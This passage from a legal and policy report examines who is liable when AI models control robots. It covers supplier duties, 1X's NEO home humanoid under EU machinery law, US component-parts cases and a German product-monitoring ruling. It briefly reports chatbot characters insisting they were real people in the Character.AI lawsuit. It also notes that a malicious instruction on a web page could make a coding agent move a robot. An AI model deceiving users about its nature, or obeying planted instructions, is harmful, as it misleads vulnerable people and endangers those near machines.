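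Between them, the three suppliers give a robot builder a disclaimer, a set of prohibitions and some experiments. Google, the most explicit of the three, has also done the most to declare robots an intended use. A supplier that wanted to limit its legal exposure would therefore have reason to publish less.

### Whether suppliers should owe more

The case for heavier duties is mainly that the supplier is best placed to know the model's faults. Only the supplier can examine and retrain a closed model, and its corrections reach every machine that uses the model. If 1,000 integrators each had to discover that a model misreads a room with a child in it, many would miss the problem. A large supplier can also afford the testing. At the $5 Toropov paid per attempt on a real robot, 100 trials in each of six situations would cost about $3,000 per model, not counting staff and equipment.

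The case is stronger still where there is no competent integrator. Someone who plugs a laptop into a robot and lets the model write the code that connects them may have neither the skill nor the legal duty to assess the risks. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* adds that such an agent has access to the same web, files and desktop it uses for other work. A malicious instruction on a web page could in principle make the robot move. A careful integrator would cut that access in a factory, but a hobbyist may not think to do so.

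Opponents can reply that the supplier doesn't know the machine. A wrong position that is harmless in a desktop arm barely able to lift a litre of water may kill someone in front of an industrial robot. Results depend so heavily on the body and the control method that a good score on one robot would be weak evidence of how the model performs on another. The integrator can also protect people with a fence and a scanner even when the model is wrong, and the supplier can't provide equivalent protection through any amount of training.

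Imposing heavy duties on suppliers whose models control robots would also create a practical problem, because the suppliers' easiest response would be to ban that use in their terms of service. People would still connect the models to robots, as the turret's builder did despite a ban on weapons, and suppliers would stop publishing the tests and guides that make this safer. Publishers of open models would find heavy duties even harder to meet, because they lose control of a model once people download it.

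These objections are convincing against making the supplier guarantee that every robot is safe, but much weaker against requiring it to test and disclose. A supplier doesn't need to know about the customer's fence to report how often its model misjudged a distance on a few common robots, how long its slowest answers took, and when it will replace the model. If a supplier has run no robot tests, the law could at least require it to tell builders so.

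It is hard to decide which suppliers such a duty should cover. If it covered only those that declare robots as a use, it would burden Google because of its guide and spare a competitor that offered an equally capable model without one. It would be fairer to include any supplier that knows, from its own or public tests, that people can use its model to control robots. The Commission might not need a new law for this. It has promised to review its guidelines as the technology develops, and it could state in them that the hardware item in Annex XII is "applicable" to every such model.

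## A household humanoid sold to do any chore

1X, a robotics company in California, makes NEO, a humanoid for private homes. It trains the model, builds the body and sells the finished robot, so it can't easily blame another supplier. If 1X sold NEO in the EU, it would be the provider of its AI system and, if NEO counts as machinery, the robot's manufacturer too. NEO's purpose is harder to establish, because 1X promises that the robot will keep learning new chores.

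### NEO at the end of 2026

1X opened pre-orders for its NEO robot on 28 October 2025. It set the price at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026, mainly in the United States, and other markets from 2027 (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, *NEO Home Robot*, 2025). Renters must commit to six months (Merritt, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, 2026). The company sold out its first year's production of 10,000 robots in five days. It then gave its own staff priority for the first units so that they could test them at home (1X, *NEO Factory*, 2026).

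Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026), and 1X does not appear to have announced a customer delivery by early December. A competitor, the Chinese company UBTECH, had 11,000 orders for its consumer humanoid before delivering any, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026).

The launch announcement lists chores such as folding laundry, organising shelves, fetching things and opening the door to guests. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* describes NEO as a general-purpose home robot. 1X's longer-term plans also include building robots and supporting chip factories.

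1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to "personal, domestic use" and forbid customers to resell it. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, has said that the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. But OODAloop reports that 1X's website shows the robot unloading a dishwasher, and a dishwasher that has just finished usually contains hot plates and sharp knives. An owner who has seen the pictures is unlikely to remove the knives before letting the robot unload it.

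1X's pre-order terms describe the information on its website as a general illustration, not a guarantee. This disclaimer may help 1X in a contract dispute, but it wouldn't narrow the robot's intended purpose under the AI Act, which treats sales material as evidence of that purpose.

### When an employee takes over

NEO does chores using Redwood, 1X's own AI model. For a chore that Redwood hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. The owner must consent each time, and the rings on the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. According to 1X's order page, *NEO*, owners can also pilot the robot themselves from anywhere with a phone and a headset.

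It is unclear how often employees will have to step in. NEO did nothing autonomously in a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Børnich said it would do most things in the home by itself when it shipped, but OODAloop notes that 1X has not specified which ones.

If the robot drops a pan on a visitor's foot, responsibility depends on who or what was controlling it. If it was an employee, 1X would probably be responsible, as a cleaning company is for a careless cleaner, and the visitor wouldn't need to find a fault in the robot. If it was Redwood, responsibility would depend on whether the product was unsafe. If the owner was piloting the robot from a hotel room, the owner may be to blame. 1X probably holds the only record of who or what was in control at that moment.

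The remote sessions also affect the robot's purpose. 1X uses them to train the model, so a chore that an employee does by remote control in March may be done by the robot alone in June. The chores that customers book therefore help determine what the robot will be able to do.

### Whether housework is a specific application

NEO is machinery under the European Union's Machinery Regulation only if it has a "specific application", meaning well-defined operations. Folding a shirt is a well-defined operation, unlike "help around the house". The definition does not limit a machine to one application, so a workshop machine that both saws and planes is still machinery. NEO therefore probably meets the definition because of the chores that 1X names, whatever else it may learn later.

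Point (f) of the definition supports this, because it includes an assembly that lacks only the software for "the specific application foreseen by the manufacturer". If 1X delivered the robot first and the laundry program six months later, NEO would be machinery from the start, because 1X had planned for laundry. Point (f) doesn't cover a chore that nobody at 1X had thought of, but the other chores would already have brought the robot under the Regulation.

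A competitor that sold an identical body as a "platform for developers", without naming any chores, might avoid the Regulation, like the seller of a robot-arm kit, even though both robots could hurt a child in the same ways.

### The exclusion for household appliances

NEO has a better chance of qualifying for another exclusion from the Regulation. Article 2(2)(p) excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, so the radio directive applies to it. The remaining question is whether a humanoid is a household appliance.

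The Commission's guide to the old Machinery Directive, which has a similar exclusion, describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking, but not garden machinery or power tools for home repairs. Folding laundry and tidying shelves are housekeeping, and 1X's ban on non-domestic use matches the exclusion almost word for word. A robot that also trims the hedge or drills holes for shelves would fit the exclusion less well.

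However, under the old directive the Commission recognised ISO 13482, a safety standard that covers servant robots in homes, which makes little sense if every such robot is an appliance. A court might also think that the legislators had stationary machines like dishwashers in mind, not one that can walk into a child's room.

The answer matters because the radio directive's safety rules are much less detailed than the Machinery Regulation's. The directive adopts the safety objectives of the low-voltage directive, which require protection against non-electrical dangers "revealed by experience", but there is little experience of humanoids in homes. The General Product Safety Regulation would cover some of the remaining risks, and it requires companies to consider a product's learning functions where relevant. But 1X would not have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems and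 on keeping a self-evolving machine to a defined task. The exclusion would apply because the robot works in a home, even though homes can include toddlers and people there usually have no safety training.

### Assessing a list of chores that never ends

If NEO is machinery, 1X's risk assessment has to cover both the abilities the robot has at delivery and those 1X expects software updates to add. The Regulation defines a machine's lifetime to include digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, and 1X advertises that NEO's abilities grow with every update.

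A company cannot examine every chore an owner might think of, but it can set limits that apply to every chore and assess the dangers that remain within those limits.

| Limit | Harm it can prevent | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed and force | Hard blows, crushed fingers | A slow hand holding a knife |
| No hot, sharp or heavy objects | Burns, cuts, dropped loads | Objects that the model misidentifies |
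| Rooms the robot may not enter | Accidents in the nursery | A child who walks into the kitchen |
| Fixed list of chores | Accidents during chores nobody has assessed | Mistakes within a listed chore |

The speed limit matters more than NEO's knitted suit might suggest. 1X gives the top speed of the hands as 8 metres per second. At that speed, a 2 kg frying pan hits as hard as one dropped from this height:

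h = v² ÷ 2g = 8² ÷ (2 × 9.8) ≈ 3.3 metres

The robot's padding doesn't cover the pan. 1X also gives a head-injury score below 250. Carmakers use the same scale in crash tests, and the American limit for an average adult male dummy is 700. The score is reassuring, but 1X doesn't say on the page whether it is for a swinging arm or a falling robot, or whether the hand was empty. The company could set a much lower speed for work near people, since 8 metres per second is far faster than folding towels requires.

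The rule on objects is harder to enforce, because a hot pan looks the same as a cold one. A temperature sensor in the hand would be more reliable than the camera. Enforcing the rule for knives depends on recognition, which was unreliable in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations.

These limits would not prevent every danger. A robot told to put away the shopping might leave dishwasher tablets on a low shelf, where a toddler later finds them. The tablets are light, cold and blunt, the robot moved slowly, and putting away shopping would be on any list of chores. 1X could write a rule for cleaning products, but only if someone had anticipated the danger.

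### Standards for homes and for robots that balance

ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard, comes closest to covering NEO. It applies to personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and handle things, and its revision widens the scope to service robots in general. It requires the maker to identify hazards from wrong autonomous decisions, people who move unexpectedly, and uncertainty about the objects the robot handles. The maker must keep the risk from wrong decisions acceptable by making them rarer or limiting their effects. This approach suits a robot with many tasks. But the assessment starts from the maker's intended use, and the standard doesn't explain how to describe a use that grows with every update.

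The 2014 edition also excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. 1X lists a maximum running speed for NEO of 6.2 metres per second, about 22 kilometres per hour. On a strict reading, this puts NEO outside the standard on home robots, although 1X could bring it under the limit by lowering its top speed in software.

The other difficulty is balance. When an industrial arm detects a fault, it can usually cut the power to its motors and stand still. A humanoid that does this falls over. If a rigid, uniform robot of NEO's height, 1.68 metres, tipped over from a standing position, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second:

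v = √(3 × g × h) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.68) ≈ 7 m/s

A real robot can bend its knees to come down more gently, but only while its motors have power. An emergency stop therefore needs a controlled way of sitting or kneeling that works even when someone is lying on the floor in front of the robot.

The draft standard ISO 25785-1 is for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their stability, whether they move on legs or wheels. An employer can train people, keep them away from a walking robot or mark a path on the floor, but a family can't be expected to do any of this at home. A maker of home humanoids can borrow methods from the draft, but complying with it wouldn't show that the robot is safe around children.

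### Skills from an app store

1X decides what goes into its updates, but Unitree, the Chinese maker of the robot dog in Anthropic's experiment, has opened an app store where owners of its humanoids can download movements such as dances. Suppose an outside developer offers a kicking routine in a store like this, and a robot running it in a living room breaks a child's arm.

The Machinery Regulation places hardly any duties on the developer, since the routine is software without a safety function. This is odd, because the Regulation covers "interchangeable equipment", a device that an operator attaches to a machine to give it a new function. A company that makes a mowing attachment for tractors must assess its risks and put a CE mark on it. A downloaded kicking routine also gives the robot a new function, but the words "device" and "assembled" in the definition suggest that it covers only hardware.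 The next definition, for safety components, expressly includes software, so the legislators could have included it here too.

Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the robot's maker. A company that runs an app store for its own robot can't argue that it didn't foresee new skills, so downloading one from the store is probably not a substantial modification that makes someone else the manufacturer. The maker has to design the robot so that no skill in the store makes it dangerous. It can keep the limits on speed, force and balance in software that skills can't change, and test skills before offering them. Kicking is harder to make safe this way, because a speed or force limit low enough to make a kick harmless would also stop the robot from kicking properly.

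If the owner gets the skill from somewhere else, the maker has a better defence, especially if the owner had to break a lock to install it. Private owners who modify their own robots don't take on a manufacturer's duties, so perhaps nobody has to assess that skill. Liability law can still hold someone responsible after an accident, and the maker's control over the software after the sale matters there.

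Extending the definition of interchangeable equipment to software would give commercial skill developers duties of their own. These duties seem fair for a company that sells a cooking skill to thousands of households, but they would be excessive for a student who uploads a dance. The exception for non-commercial supply might not protect the student if the store shares its revenue with them. The maker would also have to share information about how the robot falls and how hard it can hit, because developers know less about this than the maker does.

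### Proposals for robots without a fixed task

Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for AI that acts in the physical world, along with clearer liability rules. They argue that high autonomy and continuous learning undermine current safety testing methods. Since legislation is slow, they recommend that industry write standards in the meantime. But they warn that new rules could make robots less safe if legislators ignore existing laws.

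The EU could require outside assessment of household humanoids without a new law. Under Article 6 of the Machinery Regulation, the Commission can add a category of machines to the list that a notified body must always assess. The category must present a serious inherent risk and meet one of four further conditions. Two of these fit humanoids well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Any Member State can raise a concern about a missing category, and the Commission must then assess it immediately, though it doesn't have to act on the result.

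The Commission would have little evidence to work with. Article 6 requires it to consider accident data for at least the preceding four years, and there is none for robots that have barely reached their first customers. If the Commission waited for that data, people would be injured in the meantime. The condition about uncertain methods seems to be meant for this situation, but the Commission would still have to show that the risk is serious.

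There are practical objections too. A notified body could test fifty chores, and the owner might still ask for one it had not tested. A certificate could then make people trust the robot more than the tests justify. If every update needed a new examination, fixes for dangerous faults would arrive later. Small companies would find the cost hardest to bear. The category would also be hard to define, because a rule for humanoids would miss a robot with two arms on a wheeled base, which can do most of the same chores.

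These objections apply mainly to certifying chores. An outside examiner doesn't need a complete list of chores to check how fast the arms can move near a person, how the robot comes down when a motor fails, whether a downloaded skill can change the limits, and whether the log records who was in control. The category could cover any mobile robot, whatever its shape, that handles objects on the spoken or typed orders of untrained people. The robot that put dishwasher tablets on the low shelf would pass such an examination, so the maker would still have to collect reports of such accidents and correct the robots already in people's homes.

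## Workers injured by robots, and US courts on component suppliers and integrators

Household humanoids have hardly any accident record yet, so the evidence comes from industrial robots. In US workplace-safety data for 2015 to 2022, researchers found 77 robot accidents that caused 93 injuries, according to Manufacturing Dive. Some of the workers lost fingers, and others broke bones in the head, torso, legs or feet.

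Employers in the United States pay for workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that covers an injured worker's treatment and part of their lost wages without proof of fault. In return, state laws bar most lawsuits against the employer. The insurance generally pays nothing for pain, so badly injured workers often sue the companies that supplied the machine. Some of those companies can use the component-parts doctrine as a defence, and a company that rents out an AI model might try to use it too.

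### When the maker of a part has to pay

The best-known version of the doctrine is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. It is not binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 as an accurate statement of Tennessee law in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001).

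As the law firm Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* sets out, the seller of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

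For example, a motor's maker has to pay for the damage if the motor is badly wired and catches fire. If the motor is sound and a customer builds it into a garden shredder without a guard, the maker doesn't have to pay for injuries unless it helped design the shredder.

In a lawsuit over deaths linked to a generator, the plaintiffs argued that Fuji, which made the engine, should have warned people about the generator's dangers. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the trial court held that Fuji had made only a component and owed no such duty. Veen (2009), in *Products liability*, an article for lawyers who represent injured people, describes this as one of the defences manufacturers favour most.

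The doctrine has two main justifications. The official comments to section 5 describe liability for a sound component as unjust and inefficient, because the supplier would have to examine a product it did not help develop and have enough expertise to check the decisions of a company already responsible for the result. The second justification is cost. A valve may have thousands of uses, and finding out about each one and warning of its dangers could cost more than making the valve. Suppliers might then raise the price or stop selling it.

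A general-purpose model has even more uses than a valve, so the argument about cost seems to apply well. The argument about expertise is weaker, because the buyer of a motor can measure its torque and work out what it will do, but an integrator can't do this with a rented model.

The Tennessee court referred to comment e of section 5 on when a supplier's participation becomes substantial. Under that comment, a supplier participates substantially if the product's maker invites it to design a part specifically for the product or to help change the product so that the part fits, or if it plays a substantial role in choosing the part. Making a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, nor is technical advice alone.

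The law firm Hodgson Russ writes that suppliers of off-the-shelf parts often avoid liability if they stay out of the end product's design. The defence can still succeed if the supplier had some contact with the customer. In a case under Ohio law described by National Law Review, the court ruled for the maker of a switch in a vehicle's brake system even though there had been some discussions about the switch. The conditions at issue included how the switch was mounted and whether it always had power, which are decisions about the vehicle rather than the switch.

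### The death of Wanda Holbrook

In July 2015 a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia car-parts plant in Michigan. Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of the plant, had bought the robots from the manufacturer FANUC and hired the Canadian integrator Prodomax to build automated production lines with them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan describes the accident in detail in the main ruling in the case, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021).

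The line had six zones with retractable walls between them. Before entering a zone, a worker had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls so that robots in adjacent zones couldn't reach in. The other zones kept running.

A robot got stuck while reaching over a lowered wall to pick up a hitch in the next zone. Holbrook shut down the robot's zone and went in. To free the robot, she had to get to the hitch, and the rules required her to leave and request entry at the next zone's door. She climbed over the lowered wall instead, so the next zone still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down.

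Sensors in that zone detected whether a hitch was in place, but a shift of four millimetres could make them report an empty fixture, and this apparently happened. A robot from a third zone reached in to deliver a new hitch and crushed Holbrook's head. Within hours, a change to the program made all three zones shut down whenever someone opened a door to any of them.

Holbrook's husband William sued in 2017. Courthouse News reported that the complaint named FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric as makers of the robots, and Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax as companies that had helped with the installation. The claims ended differently for each role:

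| Company | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the robot makers | None of its machines was involved | Judge ruled for it in August 2019 |
| FANUC | Made the robots on the line | Left the case by agreement in June 2021 |
| Flex-N-Gate | Bought the robots and ordered the line | Judge dismissed the claims in September 2021 |
| Prodomax | Designed, built and programmed the line | Judge dismissed the negligence claim but let the product-liability claims continue |

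The first result comes from Law360's list of rulings in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. FANUC left the case by agreement, so the judge never decided whether the maker of a sound robot is responsible for a production line that someone else designed. She also applied Michigan's product-liability statute rather than section 5. The case is therefore most useful on the integrator's responsibility.

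### A program as part of the machine's design

William Holbrook argued that it was negligent to program the line so that an open door stopped only one zone. To avoid Michigan's cap on product liability damages, he also argued that the program was not a product and that Prodomax had essentially provided a service.

Judge Hala Jarbou disagreed. She held that the program was either a product or a component of the line, because the robots would not have moved together without it. It was also part of the line's design, since it determined when the robots moved and how much of the line kept running during maintenance. It made no difference that Prodomax had completed the programming after installing the line.

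The same reasoning would probably cover the code and standing instructions that connect a language model to a robot arm. They also determine when the arm moves and stops, and an integrator may well change them after the arm is installed. But other states may not follow this ruling. Michigan's statute has an unusually broad definition of a product, which includes "any and all component parts". *Software Liability* (2022), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that courts have largely found software not to be a product and calls the decision a possible outlier.

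Once the negligence claim was gone, no claim remained against Flex-N-Gate, because both sides agreed that it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller. Flex-N-Gate had ordered the line but was not subject to product liability. Similarly, a factory that orders a complete robot cell probably doesn't become its manufacturer under EU machinery law.

### The misuse that the integrator foresaw

Prodomax's main defence was that Holbrook had misused the line. In Michigan a manufacturer isn't liable for misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax said that it had expected workers to follow the safety procedures, that nobody had reported anyone climbing the walls, and that no one could have expected a worker to do something so dangerous.

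The judge found that Prodomax had foreseen people crossing between zones. Its engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to prevent this. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a platform in front of it. On the safety procedures, the judge remarked that most manufacturers intend people to use their products safely.

An integrator that tells its model never to hand a knife to a child would be in a similar position, because the instruction would show that the integrator had thought of this danger. The judge rejected only the defence of unforeseeable misuse, so her ruling does not necessarily punish companies for taking precautions. She did not find that the line was defective, and she allowed that it may have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

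Michigan has a separate defence for dangers that a manufacturer can't remove without substantially compromising the product's usefulness. The judge's example was a chainsaw. The integrator of a general-purpose robot might argue that a robot limited to harmless objects would be of little use, as a kitchen robot would be if it weren't allowed to touch knives. The argument would not excuse a missing scanner, because a robot that stops when someone comes near can still do its job.

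### Standard terms and legal bills

Flex-N-Gate also wanted Prodomax to pay its legal costs. Its purchase orders, worth about $3.5 million, linked to standard terms that required the supplier to defend it against lawsuits. Prodomax's earlier quotation had its own terms, which included no such duty. In October 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan held that Prodomax's duty to pay depended on whether its quotation was a binding offer, and left that question to a jury. If the quotation was only an invitation to order, Flex-N-Gate's terms would apply and Prodomax would have to pay for the defence.

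Paperwork from early 2013 could therefore determine who paid the legal bills for an accident in 2015. AI companies also use such clauses; Comma.ai, for instance, requires users of its driving software to cover claims arising from their use. An integrator that accepts a model supplier's standard terms without reading them may have agreed to pay the supplier's legal bills, even for an accident in which the supplier was partly at fault. Such a clause doesn't stop an injured worker from suing the supplier, which then has to recover the money from the integrator.

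The published rulings don't show how the claims against Prodomax ended.

### A technician sues Tesla and FANUC

The robots in the Holbrook case were working when the accident happened, but Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, says that a robot injured him while he was helping to take it apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, on 22 July 2023. According to the complaint, which Manufacturing Dive quotes, a Tesla engineer was trying to remove a motor from the base of a FANUC robot when the arm suddenly released, striking Hinterdobler with the force of a counterweight of about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes) and knocking him unconscious.

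He sued Tesla and FANUC for $51 million in July 2025, and the case later moved from state to federal court. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that workers' compensation is the only remedy California law allows. No ruling on that request appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

The component-parts doctrine may be of limited use to FANUC. Hinterdobler was working on the robot itself, so the first question would be whether the robot was defective, for example because its design or instructions made it too easy to release the arm by accident. FANUC could reply that the robot was sound and that Tesla's staff took it apart carelessly. The complaint gives that argument some support by alleging that the robot was in an area of the factory "not designated for such equipment" at the time.

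If Tesla's request succeeds, FANUC could be the only defendant left, but it wouldn't necessarily have to pay for Tesla's mistakes. Under California law, a jury can assign part of the fault to an employer that is immune from the lawsuit, and the other defendant then pays for pain and distress only in proportion to its own share. The Independent reports that Hinterdobler wants $30 million for pain and distress. If a jury awarded all of it and put two thirds of the fault on Tesla and the rest on FANUC, FANUC would pay $10 million and nobody would pay the other $20 million.

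Nothing in the reports suggests that a language model controlled the robot. But an employer who connects a model to a robot arm that then injures an employee could have the same immunity. If so, the employee could sue only the arm's maker, the integrator and perhaps the model's supplier.

### Google as the maker of a component

No US court appears to have ruled yet on an injury from a machine controlled by a general-purpose model. The nearest decision is about a chatbot app, Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters in the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims continue, including one against Google as a component manufacturer.

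Google's connection to the app was unusually close. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the founders of Character Technologies had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left in 2021 to start their own company. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app had been "invented and initially built at Google". From May 2023 Google supplied the computing power for the app. In August 2024, after Setzer's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the company's model and rehired the founders.

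Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Google argued more specifically that the complaint identified no Google component in the app and no substantial participation by Google in integrating one. The judge found the allegations sufficient. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have been developed or run without Google's infrastructure. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* also lists the allegation that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

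Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's conclusion that this "considerable level of involvement" supported Garcia's theory. The judge's reasoning is close to section 5, although a Florida Bar Journal article, *The Buck Stops Here*, had treated it as an open question whether Florida would adopt that section. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed and had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

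The decision is a weak precedent because it came early in the case. The defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case before anyone presented evidence, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge therefore decided only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved her allegations. The companies agreed to settle before Garcia had to do so. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that they reached the agreement in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

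The harm in this case also came from conversation. Some of the alleged defects were in how the app presented the model, such as characters that insisted they were real people, but the model's words reached Setzer directly. In a robot case, an integrator can put a speed limit, a scanner and a fence between the model's output and a worker, so a court would have to examine which of these failed and who designed it.

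### What the model supplier did for the integrator

Suppose the pump factory's packing cell is in Tennessee, where section 5 applies, and the arm hits a worker. If the supplier only rented out its model on the terms it offers everyone, it resembles the maker of the generator's engine. The integrator wrote the program that turns the model's answers into movements, and chose the fence and the scanner. The supplier could have foreseen that someone would connect the model to a robot, but that doesn't mean it took part in connecting them.

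Garcia's allegations about infrastructure could undermine this conclusion. Every model rented over the internet runs on servers the supplier provides, and a robot cell built around the model can't work without them. If providing servers were enough to count as substantial participation, suppliers of rented models would lose almost all of the doctrine's protection, while companies that publish models for download would keep it. The Florida judge probably did not intend such a broad rule, because she relied on Google's alleged involvement as a whole, including the model's origin.

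The worker could also try to show that the model was defective in itself, in which case participation doesn't matter. This would be difficult if the only evidence was one wrong position, since every current model sometimes returns one. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. So the worker would need to show that the supplier could reasonably have built a model that made fewer such mistakes.

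Missing warnings may be easier to prove. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, California's standard jury instruction with notes on the case law, treats a warning defect as a defect in the component. A supplier would struggle to defend itself if its own tests showed that its model overlooks people near a robot and it told nobody. Publishing the results would help its defence, particularly if it sent them to customers who build robots. In the EU, however, a supplier that publishes advice for robot builders risks declaring robots to be an intended use.

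### Engineering help

Many AI companies send engineers to important customers. An engineer who explains the format of the model's commands gives technical advice, which by itself is not substantial participation. But if the engineer writes the adapter between the model and the arm and confuses centimetres with millimetres, so that the arm moves ten times as far as it should, the supplier has helped to design the cell and its work has caused the defect.

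If a pump part flies over a fence that the integrator built too low, the same engineer's work on the adapter wouldn't make the supplier liable. California's jury instruction likewise requires that the integration the supplier took part in caused the defect that injured someone.

Recommendations are harder to classify. Suppose the engineer reviews the plans and suggests omitting the scanner to save money, because the model can stop the arm when it detects a person. This is advice, but it concerns which component should perform a safety function, and under comment e, a substantial role in choosing a component counts as participation. If the integrator followed the suggestion, a court would have good reason to hold the supplier liable.

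The integrator could also ask the model to write the adapter, as Anthropic's researcher did with the robot dog. Nobody at the supplier would then have worked on the cell or known about it. A court might treat the model as a tool and the adapter as the integrator's own work, as it would treat a drawing made with design software. But design software doesn't determine how a robot should respond to an error message. If suppliers advertise that their models can do an engineer's job, it seems odd to count the same advice towards participation when an employee gives it but not when the model does. The worker might do better to argue that a model that writes dangerous robot code is itself defective.

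### A model trained for one robot

The argument that the supplier participated is strongest if it trained a model specifically for the integrator's arm, using recordings of that arm packing pump parts. Comment e expressly covers parts that a supplier designs for a particular product at the maker's invitation.

The supplier could reply that it followed the integrator's specifications. This is a good defence for a company that cuts a gear from a drawing, because the drawing specifies every tooth. Nobody can specify a neural network's behaviour that completely. The integrator can specify the tasks, the speed and an acceptable error rate, but the supplier still chooses the training method and much of the data, which affect what the arm does when a worker drops a glove in the box.

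A model trained for robots in general and sold to many manufacturers falls between these cases. The supplier hasn't adapted the model to any manufacturer's machine, so the supplier may not have participated in any particular design. But a court could judge more easily whether such a model is defective, because it has a known purpose. A model that often misjudges distances is a bad robot controller, even if it might be a good writing assistant.

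A motor's maker usually has nothing more to do with the part after delivery, but the supplier of a rented model can replace it with a new version while the robot is in use. If the integrator tested one version and the robot hit the worker while running another, the supplier has changed a component of a finished machine without seeing the machine. An automatic update for all customers doesn't look much like participation in the design of one robot cell. The supplier would look more like a participant if it had promised the integrator a fixed version, or had tuned the update on data from that cell.

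### Who is left to pay

The doctrine works well for an injured worker if the integrator has money or insurance, but a small integrator may have neither. If the employer is immune and the supplier of the model took no part in integrating it into the robot, the worker may get little beyond workers' compensation, even though the richest company involved supplied the model that determined the robot's movement.

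One response would be to make model suppliers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, as Garcia argued for chatbots. JURIST quotes the law professor John O. McGinnis, who objects that courts see the harm AI does but not its less visible benefits, so strict liability could discourage useful systems. Strict liability would also give suppliers another reason to ban the use of their models in robots. Requiring integrators to carry insurance would protect the worker without this effect. An insurer would have a reason to inspect the robot cell before the arm started moving, and to charge more if only the language model could stop the arm.

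## A motorcycle fairing made by another firm, and the EU's new liability rules

Someone injured by a robot in the European Union can bring two kinds of claim. They must prove that a company or person was careless under national fault law, or that a product was defective under product liability law, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. A new EU directive on product liability expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Fault law still matters, partly because of a German judgment that made a motorcycle manufacturer responsible for monitoring what people attach to its motorcycles.

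### The Honda decision

A rider died after a Honda motorcycle became unstable at high speed. The motorcycle had a handlebar fairing, a shell that shields the rider from the wind, made by another company. On 9 December 1986, in case VI ZR 65/86, the Bundesgerichtshof held that a manufacturer must watch for dangers that arise when people combine its product with other companies' accessories. If it finds such a danger, it may have to warn owners, even if its product is safe on its own.

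The duty to monitor products after sale was still fairly new. In the article *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* ("Manufacturers' Duties to Recall and Warn"), Schwenzer traces the duty's general recognition to a 1981 ruling on the fungicide Benomyl, which required manufacturers to keep following scientific and technical developments in their field. The Honda decision extended the duty to things that the manufacturer had neither made nor sold.

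Under this duty, a manufacturer must check the accessories that its product needs in order to work, those it recommends, and those it has made easy to attach, for example with drilled holes or brackets. It has to check other accessories only if it has a concrete reason to suspect danger. Because liability here depends on fault, a manufacturer that monitored carefully and found nothing does not have to pay damages.

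The court later limited what a manufacturer must do once it finds a danger. In a 2008 case, an insurance fund had paid to refit nursing beds that could catch fire, and it tried unsuccessfully to recover the money from their maker. The insurance guide *Ratgeber Produkthaftpflicht* lists the case among the German recall rulings. A manufacturer must do what is necessary to avert the danger, and a warning is often enough. Under a 2009 ruling on car airbags that had gone off without a collision, a manufacturer must warn users about dangers that no reasonable design can remove, if it may sell the product at all.

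### Should an arm maker watch the models?

A robot arm's programming interface is like the brackets on a motorcycle, because it lets people attach something the manufacturer did not make. The case for a duty may be even stronger than it was against Honda, because a motorcycle runs without a fairing, but an arm needs a program to direct it. Planning software is therefore closer to an accessory that the product needs in order to work.

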